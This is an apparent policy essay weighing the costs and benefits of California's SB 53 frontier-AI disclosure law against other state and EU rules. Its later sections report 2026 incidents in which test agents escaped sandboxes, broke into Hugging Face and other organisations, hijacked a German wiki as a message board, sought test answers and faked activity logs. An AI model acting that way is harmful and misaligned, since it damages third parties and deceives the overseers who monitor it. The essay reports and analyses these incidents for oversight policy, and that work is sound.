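In its frontier AI framework, the most important of these documents, the company describes how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it stops people from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The confidential reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request. From 2027 the office must send the governor and the Legislature a yearly summary of incidents, without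 company names.

A critical safety incident is one of four events:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
4. Outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

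If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. But only the fourth kind of event can occur before any harm is done. Under this wording, thieves could copy a model's weights and the company would not have to report the theft to the state until it injured somebody or led to catastrophic damage.

Companies may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

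A large developer must also follow the framework it has published. If it does not, or if it withholds a document, misleads the public or fails to report an incident, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and it does not apply to smaller frontier developers. The maximum is close to the $912,500 that a seller of vinyl belts could owe under Proposition 65 for one violation lasting a year.

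The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists how the bill's author weakened it to reduce opposition. Earlier versions had a maximum penalty of $10 million, required independent audits from 2030 and set the revenue threshold at $100 million. They would also have made companies' assessments of their internal models public. Anthropic supported the final bill, but the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which represent technology companies, still opposed it.

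### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect at the start of 2027. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, think its similarities to SB 53 matter more than the differences. According to Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, the act requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

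Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* gives its deadlines as 72 hours, or 24 if people may be in imminent danger. Illinois also requires large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. No other American jurisdiction does, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislators had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

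Companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have done. The Act's safety duties begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Code also covers harmful manipulation.

| | Deadline for reporting an incident | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | The company says how far it used outside evaluators |
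| New York | 72 hours | The company says whether it used outside evaluators |
| Illinois | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Yearly independent audit |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Independent evaluation of new models, unless they are similarly safe to earlier ones |

In the EU, a company has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. The theft of model weights counts as a breach even if nobody has been hurt, so a company would have to report it to the EU regulator but might not have to report it to California's.

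Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 gives the public only a "disclosure of intentions", without evidence that a company can do what it intends or has done it. This criticism is a little harsh, because the transparency report must summarise the results of risk assessments. But nobody outside the company has to confirm those results, and such checking was one of the conditions that made disclosure work for restaurants.

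Illinois fills only part of this gap. Its auditors check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass easily. The European Code goes further. For example, it recommends that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before its release.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A law requiring developers to describe their safety tests can stay the same as the tests improve, while one that named specific tests would soon be out of date.

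### What a mandate adds if companies already publish

The argument that SB 53 costs little to comply with rests on what companies already do. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities already has the results, because it needs them to decide whether to release the model. It also has people who write safety documents, so sharing what it knows should cost little more than editing and a lawyer's time. The Legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already writing and publishing frameworks voluntarily. The law also lets them put the required information in the longer reports they already publish with new models.

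This argument has the same weakness as the economists' point about voluntary disclosure. If companies would publish the documents anyway, the law costs almost nothing, but the public also learns almost nothing new from it. The low cost therefore cannot justify the law by itself.

SB 53's benefits come only from what it makes companies do that they would not otherwise do. The Legislature found that some developers' reports were inconsistent and insufficient, and Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry. Before SB 53, a company that published a framework voluntarily could abandon it when it became inconvenient. Now it has to publish any material change within 30 days and give a reason. The law also requires quarterly summaries of the risks from models that companies use only internally, which California did not require before. Those summaries may be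 the most useful part of the law, but they require new work from companies, and the public cannot read them.

### Pricing the paperwork

A rule that the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed under President Biden is a useful guide to the cost of SB 53's paperwork. It would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to the department every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department estimated that this would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, and it expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies.

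Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides the 5,000 hours among 15 companies and gets 333 hours each. Five companies would have needed 1,000 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the lawyers' wage that Rinehart takes from a California study, the industry's total cost would have been about $500,000.

Rinehart thinks official estimates like this one are too low, and offers several kinds of evidence. Three business groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too few. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company said the rule could cost each business between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. California's official estimates for its privacy rules assume that employees do the work, but many small businesses would have to hire contractors, whose rates Rinehart puts at almost three to more than four times the official wage. Rinehart also asked three AI models to estimate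 the hours as a compliance officer would. Claude's estimate for the first year was 1,140 hours, Grok's was 380 and ChatGPT's was 280.

The evidence is mixed. Business groups have a reason to give high figures, and a payments company has no special knowledge of what it takes to report on a frontier model. One of the three AI models' estimates was below the official number, and a second was close to it. Rinehart also cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which checks federal agencies' work. The review found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. This shows that agencies are bad at estimating paperwork, but not that their estimates are usually too low.

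Even so, a careful estimate should allow that Rinehart may be right. If 15 companies each paid what the payments executive predicted, the total would be between $8.6 million and $12.2 million a year, around 20 times the cost of the official hours at a lawyer's wage. A round figure of $10 million a year for SB 53 therefore probably errs in its critics' favor. That is about $667,000 per company, or 0.13 per cent of the revenue of the smallest business that can count as a large frontier developer.

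California also has to pay to administer the law. The Office of Emergency Services must build a secure way to receive reports, read them and summarise them every year. The Department of Technology must review the law's definitions annually, and the Attorney General must report on whistleblower disclosures and bring any lawsuits. If this took ten full-time officials at $200,000 each, it would cost $2 million a year. The staffing is a guess, and it may be too low for the law to work well. The office also needs staff who understand AI, or it could learn nothing from the reports it receives.

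### Costs that are not on a timesheet

A detailed account of how a company tests its models could help a competitor, and one of how it guards their weights could help someone steal them. Letting companies redact these details reduces both risks, but each redaction also reduces what readers learn. Cigarette warnings don't raise this problem, because nobody can use them to make a more dangerous cigarette. Some of what the public would most like to know about a frontier model, such as how far it can help somebody make a weapon, is dangerous to publish in full.

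The legal risk is harder to fix. Because a company must keep the promises in its framework, it has a reason to promise little. Suppose one company writes that an outside laboratory will test every new model for 20 days, while another writes that it will involve third parties "where appropriate". Both then give outsiders ten days to test each model. Only the first has broken the law, although both did the same thing and the first told readers more about its plans.

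Lawyers who review a draft framework will notice this and tend to replace "will" with "may" and numbers with adjectives, making the document less informative each time. The good-faith exception doesn't help much, since it protects mistaken statements but not broken promises. The European Code partly avoids the problem by setting some minimum standards, which a company that signs cannot escape by writing vaguely. Illinois's yearly audit may make the problem worse by increasing the chance that someone will notice a broken promise.

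Because fines are capped at $1 million, companies have less reason to make their promises vague, but also less reason to keep them. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day. If keeping a promise would delay an important release by a month, breaking it could easily be cheaper, unless the bad publicity cost more than the fine.

### One in a hundred, or one in ten thousand

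At $10 million a year, the break-even reduction depends on the size of the disaster that disclosure might prevent.

| Harm | Cut in its yearly probability needed to cover $10 million |
|---|---|
| 51 deaths, at $10 million each | about 1 in 51 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 10,000 |

This test is demanding for the smallest disasters the law covers. If SB 53 prevented only $1 billion harms, it would have to cut their yearly probability by a full percentage point, for example from 3 per cent to 2, to justify its cost. If their probability was already below 1 per cent, even eliminating them completely would not justify the cost.

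Disclosure is easier to justify when the possible disasters are very large. If a $100 billion harm has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, disclosure has to remove only a tenth of that risk to justify its cost. If the chance is one in 100, it has to remove only a hundredth. The economic case for SB 53 therefore depends mostly on harms far above the law's $1 billion threshold.

The dispute about paperwork costs matters less than the uncertainty about risk. Even if the duties cost $100 million a year, ten times the $10 million figure, they would break even by lowering the annual probability of a $100 billion harm by only 0.1 percentage points. The state's $2 million would add only a fifth to that $10 million. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by much more than a factor of ten, and nobody has a good estimate of how much publishing a framework changes that probability.

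The conclusion depends on that last number, which cannot be measured for now. By the standard that required 1.5 billion buyers in each group to test the household bottle label, detecting a 10 per cent fall in the frequency of a once-a-century disaster would take about 150,000 years with the law and another 150,000 without it.

There is also no good comparison group. A company that improves its tests because of SB 53 will release the same safer model in Texas and France, just as companies that reformulated products for Proposition 65 changed what they sold across the country. Models change so fast that comparing 2025 with 2026 would mostly measure differences between the models. The reports that might show how often things nearly go wrong are confidential.

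### Acting without the number

The Assembly committee called this an "evidence dilemma", a phrase from the International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts helped to write. Legislators who act early may impose rules that turn out to be useless, but if they wait for proof, a sudden advance in what models can do may leave no time to prepare.

Supporters of SB 53 reply that disclosure offers a way out of the dilemma because it produces the missing evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says that the law is meant to inform later policy and should not permanently settle how the United States governs advanced AI. The report is not an independent review, since Scott Singer was a lead writer of both it and the 2025 report that inspired SB 53, but its argument is good and can be quantified.

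Suppose a stricter law, passed in a few years, would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion harm by one in 1,000. That reduction would be worth $100 million a year, or perhaps $90 million after the law's own costs. If today's disclosures made legislators ten percentage points more likely to pass the law, the disclosures would be worth $9 million a year once it was in force. That would nearly cover their $10 million cost, even if they had no direct effect on any company. Disclosure could also save money by showing that a danger was smaller than people feared, so that legislators decided against an expensive rule.

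Opponents can answer that this kind of calculation justifies too much. In *Moran*, every additional line on the cologne bottle passed the test because ink is so cheap. Almost any duty concerning frontier AI also passes, because the possible harm is so large. If a disaster would cause $100 billion in harm, a second yearly report costing $10 million is justified if it cuts the probability of that disaster by only one in 10,000, and so is a third. The calculation shows how little a report has to achieve to be worth its cost, but not whether the report would achieve it.

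Costs can also spread beyond the companies a law regulates. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, accuse states such as California and New York of passing costly rules that will hold back American AI. Their complaint is much stronger against broad laws on how ordinary businesses use AI. Using official figures, Rinehart puts the ten-year cost of one California privacy rule on automated decisions at $18 billion to $28 billion. The cost is that high because the rule could apply to tens of thousands of businesses, whereas SB 53 applies to a handful of very large ones.

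On balance, the case for acting is better than the case for waiting. The paperwork is cheap compared with what these companies spend, and the Legislature can repeal the duties if they prove useless. But this defence relies on somebody learning from the reports, not just collecting them. Ziosi accepts that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

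### Bystanders

SB 53 gets little support from the other main reason for warning people, which is respect for their choices. The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's version to the rules that make companies disclose their finances to investors. The state leaves the public to decide whether a model is good or bad, on a "buyer beware" basis.

The comparison works for investors, who can sell their shares, and for a hospital deciding which company's model to use. But the people a frontier model might kill are mostly bystanders, like Scanlon's residents, and reading the published frameworks would not protect them from an epidemic that a chatbot helped to start.

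People who know what companies are doing can still act on it as citizens, by voting for tighter or looser rules. They may also reasonably feel that a company that endangers them owes them an explanation. That is a real reason to publish the documents, but it concerns collective decisions and depends on legislatures remaining free to act on them.

### Speech and federal pre-emption

A company could challenge SB 53 under the First Amendment, as businesses challenged the Proposition 65 warnings. The government can usually make a company disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, such as a model's release date, but whether a model could cause a catastrophe is unsettled and controversial.

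The state's best answer is that SB 53 lets developers choose their own words, whereas the state wrote the weedkiller warning itself. A developer can say that it considers the risk negligible, as long as it believes this reasonably and in good faith. But the state still chooses the subject, and prescribing the wording to make reports easier to compare would weaken its defence.

The federal government is a bigger threat to the law. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a group of Justice Department lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, including those that burden trade between states. By May 2026 the group existed but the list was stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

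In March the White House asked Congress to act, saying that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws where the two conflict.

None of this had repealed SB 53 by early December 2026. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the federal attempts so far is a statute. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets California accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

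Companies' main argument for a single national law is the cost of obeying many different state laws. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said at a debate that inconsistent rules hit small businesses hardest (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a fair point about AI laws in general, but a weak one about these three, because their main duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the three laws' definitions and requirements nearly identical. A company that can report an incident within 72 hours for New York can meet California's usual 15-day deadline with the same report.

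Two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, drafted the most serious federal proposal in June 2026. It was far tougher than SB 53, requiring an audit every six months and setting penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a later bill, has a narrower ban that covers new state requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reports.

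The cigarette law of 1965 shows how such a bargain can go wrong, because it required a weak warning and banned stronger ones. The 2026 draft offered much more than a warning label, but its transparency and audit rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who has proposed a similar law there, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

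The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan has been rewriting the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. This design is better if disclosure is meant to produce evidence for better rules, because states could act on what they learned. Someone would still have to decide which law is stricter. A state might require faster incident reports than Congress does but no audits, and a company would have good reason to dispute which law protects people more.

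## The AI incidents of 2026 and what disclosure changed

In July 2026, six and a half months after SB 53 took effect, the public learned that AI models under test had been breaking into other people's computers. By the state's own account, the law did not require anyone to report this. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent (a model that works through a long task on its own) had entered its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its own agents were responsible and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". It had been measuring how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models got out of the closed test environment and searched for the answers to the test.

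OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gives a fuller account. It dates the first warning signs to late May, when one of the company's teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and models reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how much these signs mattered, so they repaired the affected system and the tests resumed. Within days, agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company linked the alarm to the intrusion on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public the next day.

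After reading the news, Anthropic searched its own records. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. The company found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

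OpenAI had another incident that it did not announce. On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website and used it as a bulletin board, and that company officials had known for weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI confirmed this only after the story appeared. Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found twelve more affected sites.

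| What the public learned | Date in 2026 | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | 16 July | The victim announced it |
| The agents belonged to OpenAI | 21 July | OpenAI volunteered it |
| Claude models had entered three organisations' systems | 30 July | Anthropic volunteered it |
| A Claude model had acted without permission in a British government test | 4 August | The government testers reported it |
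| OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website | 4 September | Outside researchers and two unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's agents had reached twelve more websites | 9 September | Outside researchers |

Nothing in the table came from a report that SB 53 required. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that silence from Google, Meta and other developers did not mean their models had behaved safely, and within two months both companies had shown that the warning was right. In Grossman's apple-box model, the public would have taken silence to mean the worst. But Anthropic was silent in June because it lacked the information, like the uninformed seller in Dye's model, and nobody outside the company could tell ignorance from concealment.

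### Whether anyone had to tell California

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined whether the Hugging Face break-in met the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds of incident in the definition require more actual harm than the break-in caused, so only the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer, could apply.

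In July, they were unsure whether there had been any deception, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The law excludes tests designed to provoke the deception, but they thought this episode arguably still counted, since the test was meant to provoke hacking inside a closed environment, not an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk, because there were no injuries and little financial loss.

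The case for deception looks stronger now. On 26 August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a report on the incident. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the report found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. On catastrophic risk, OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. A lawyer for the company could still argue that stealing the answers to a test is very different from killing more than 50 people, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

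The state has taken the narrower view. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke sixteen days before METR's report, so his office may have reached that view without knowing about the logs. The office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

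That is a fair concern, because officials can be swamped by reports just as readers can be swamped by labels. But the disclosures of that summer concerned only roughly twenty outside organisations and websites. If each had needed its own report, and each report took 20 hours at $100 an hour, the companies would have spent about $40,000 in total. Officials would receive too many reports only if the law also covered every attempt by a model to get past a restriction. At OpenAI alone, more than a thousand agents found the message board. A rule that applied only when a model entered somebody else's system would exclude nearly all of that activity.

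An earlier reporting trigger would have been even more useful. If the law had required companies to report unauthorised internet access within 15 days, OpenAI's report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the agents reached Hugging Face. Even if the state had done nothing with the report, someone senior at OpenAI would have had to sign it, and the people who handled the July outage might have known what they were dealing with.

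The public does not know whether any company has filed a critical safety incident report, because the reports are confidential and the first yearly summary is not due until 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The one detailed public accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its published framework called for. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, an ability it believed this model lacked (Fortune, 2026). It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". A penalty for breaking a published promise is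 of little use if the company can interpret ambiguous wording in its own favour afterwards.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, according to Mission Local. No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 was publicly known by early December.

### Who acted on the news

Anthropic, a competitor, did more with OpenAI's July disclosure than any other reader. It says the announcement prompted its own review, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began. It had previously checked only a sample of most test records. The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, so reading 1,000 runs at random would have given about a 4 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the six.

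Anthropic's discovery also helped the victims. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing, although in one case Claude had got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The argument from low cost is strongest in cases like this, because the warning goes to one named recipient who can close the hole and change the passwords, and who has every reason to do so. If a warning takes $100 of a lawyer's time to write and has a one in a hundred chance of preventing a $100,000 loss, its expected benefit is ten times its cost. SB 53 requires reports to the state but does not require anyone to tell the victim.

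Both companies changed how they test models, but not all of the changes can be credited to disclosure. OpenAI restricted access to the model mainly responsible, delayed some training runs, tightened its closed environments and spent more on monitoring. It had already discovered the break-in, so it would presumably have done much of this without going public. Anthropic's changes are better evidence that disclosure had an effect, because they began with a search prompted by another company's disclosure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment. The company also asked its testing partners to check that each environment is sealed before they start.

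On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI was the first major lab to call for changes, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security "and compromise the third party's confidential information" (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

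A duty to monitor would fix a weakness in the state reporting rule. The deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, as the text on Counsel Stack confirms, so a company can avoid having to report by not looking for incidents. Dranove and Jin raise the same worry about drug companies running fewer studies. Anthropic's incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months. But OpenAI's definition is narrow. Agents that turn a public website into a message board may not compromise any confidential information, so the proposal might not have covered the German incident, which OpenAI had not yet made public.

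### Auditors whom nobody has to hire

On 9 September Governor Newsom signed two laws about people who check AI companies' work. Neither requires a company to report more incidents.

The first, SB 813, requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how it will recognise "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether these organizations have enough technical expertise and are not controlled by the companies they assess. A verifier may charge the company it assesses, but its fee cannot depend on the result. Under the law, no developer has to hire a verifier. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary.

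A developer might hire a verifier anyway, because a court hearing a claim that an AI model caused harm may consider an audit, which under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is much better than the rule for cigarettes, under which a weak label blocked some claims altogether. But the verifiers' yearly reports to the Legislature need only cover their own methods, funding and governance, not what they found at any company.

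The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only auditors on the register may carry out the kinds of audit the law covers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows how the bill changed. An earlier version would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking such a job only during the audit, so an auditor could still be lenient with a company and start working there soon afterwards.

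These laws may prove useful if California later makes audits compulsory, as Illinois already has, because the state will already have rules for choosing the auditors. Until then, frontier developers will undergo checks like those the restaurant inspectors made only when they agree to them.

The federal government did more to investigate AI companies than to make them report incidents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found no process for public incident reports in the final copy of the White House framework for AI companies, and Congress had passed no law on the subject. The Federal Trade Commission used its existing powers. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations and was reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards. A subpoena legally requires disclosure, but it usually comes after something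 has gone wrong, and the public may never see the documents.

### How much the published accounts left out

The first accounts gave little detail. Fortune (2026) reported that by late July the victim had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original statement. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) noted that the update involved more outside organisations than OpenAI had first reported. The August account was far better because it admitted the missed signs in May and gave a dated sequence of events, which answered several questions Arnold and Llerena had asked in July.

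Outsiders could check only part of it. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour, but OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded. Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI, who thinks the researchers did a good job but could say little about "OpenAI's organizational failures". The scope of each inquiry depended on what the company would agree to, and Anthropic later gave METR wider terms for its own incidents, including records from outside the period in question and permission for employees to share confidential information.

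Anthropic's explanation also changed. On 30 July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had mostly done as they were asked in a badly built test. By 31 August it counted two alignment problems among the causes. The models had explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Nothing suggests that the first explanation was dishonest. But the second was less flattering, and a law that requires only one report, within 15 days, will mostly collect first explanations.

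METR then reviewed a more ambitious document, the risk report in which Anthropic argued that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. In October, METR agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, not because the safeguards were convincing. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

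In November METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had also understated how much the company's AI research was speeding up. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. That is a serious reason, but the redactions mean the public has to rely on METR's judgment, which is still a good deal more credible than the company's own.

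### Scoring the frameworks

The frameworks that SB 53 requires companies to publish are easier to examine, because they are public and several companies have written one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted every rival's best practices would have scored 54 per cent.

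| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying every rival's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Measures to reduce risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The totals are low partly because of the standard used, since nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods. The gaps between the columns are harder to excuse, because at least one competitor has already made each of the missing commitments. The widest gap is in governance, which needs little new science. A company could put a named executive in charge of risk right away, but the median score for doing so was zero.

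Stelling and colleagues also found the evasive wording that SB 53's penalties encourage. Companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept. Some had weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why.

The scores measure what a company has promised, which may not reflect how careful it is. They also date from before SB 53's duties took effect, so they are most useful as a baseline. If the median is still near 18 per cent in a few years, the law will have made companies publish frameworks without getting them to promise much.

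### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so SB 53 required no transparency report on it. The law does require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but it does not specify what they should include about how a company uses its models.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose an answer. They are concerned with models that do sensitive work inside the developer, such as writing training code or testing other models, whether or not outsiders can use the same model. They would have companies answer questions of four kinds:

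- **Capabilities.** How is the model related to public ones, how does it score on a few standard tests, and what share of the company's internal computing does it use?
- **Usage.** What work does it do, and does it run unsupervised for seconds, hours or days? What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- **Safety measures.** What monitors the model, and has anyone tried to make it fool the monitors?
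- **Governance.** Which uses are forbidden, who has access, and what happens when the model does something worrying?

Some answers would help competitors, and details of the monitoring might help a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish only summaries and give the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted outsiders under confidentiality agreements. They suggest new test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They expect the extra work to be modest because companies already run the same tests on the models they release.

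The people in charge at OpenAI in June could not have used such a form to report a problem they did not know about. But a team in the company had seen the message board in May, so much of the form's value would lie in making the people in charge ask. A question such as "has any model reached the internet without permission this quarter?" would probably have uncovered the problem, provided that whoever filled in the form asked the right team.

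Another problem, according to Arnold and Llerena, is that some state laws restrict officials from passing on what companies tell them about internal use, even though the federal government is usually better placed to deal with a threat to national security. Most of the cost of a report is in producing it, so failing to share it wastes most of the money.

### Trust, verification and people who talk

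The Carnegie Endowment's November report makes the best case for sticking with SB 53. Ziosi and the other writers defend its "trust but verify" approach, arguing that companies should design their own safety practices because they hold most of the technical knowledge, while government bodies check their claims. In the writers' view, the incidents have turned hypothetical risks into documented ones and made it more urgent to get the details right, including which companies the law covers, how much frameworks should spell out and how officials should sort through incident reports. One of the writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which at least suggests that the office is hiring people who understand the subject. Another has moved to Anthropic, and an adviser to the project is now at OpenAI.

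The events of 2026 fit the "trust" in "trust but verify" better than the "verify." Trusting companies produced a good deal, including OpenAI's August account and Anthropic's search of its own records, but it did not bring the German website to light. METR, journalists and independent researchers did the verifying, but METR needed the companies' permission and the others had no right of access. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Whether it would have is uncertain, but the bill would have required yearly outside audits, so at least one kind of check would not have depended on a company's goodwill.

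The remaining source of information is people inside the companies, whose public statements have varied in usefulness. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left and called the company's culture "broken", as Digital Market Reports recounted in October. The public learns from such statements that well-informed people are worried, but they give a regulator little to investigate. The two unnamed sources in the Reuters story were more useful because they helped to establish a particular event that OpenAI had kept quiet.

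SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but late amendments narrowed the protection. Winshell (2025) reported in the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the final definition of a whistleblower leaves out most people who work for AI companies. The amendments also tied protected reports to the four kinds of critical safety incident. In Winshell's reading, an employee who spoke up before anyone was hurt would have to predict a catastrophe correctly to be protected.

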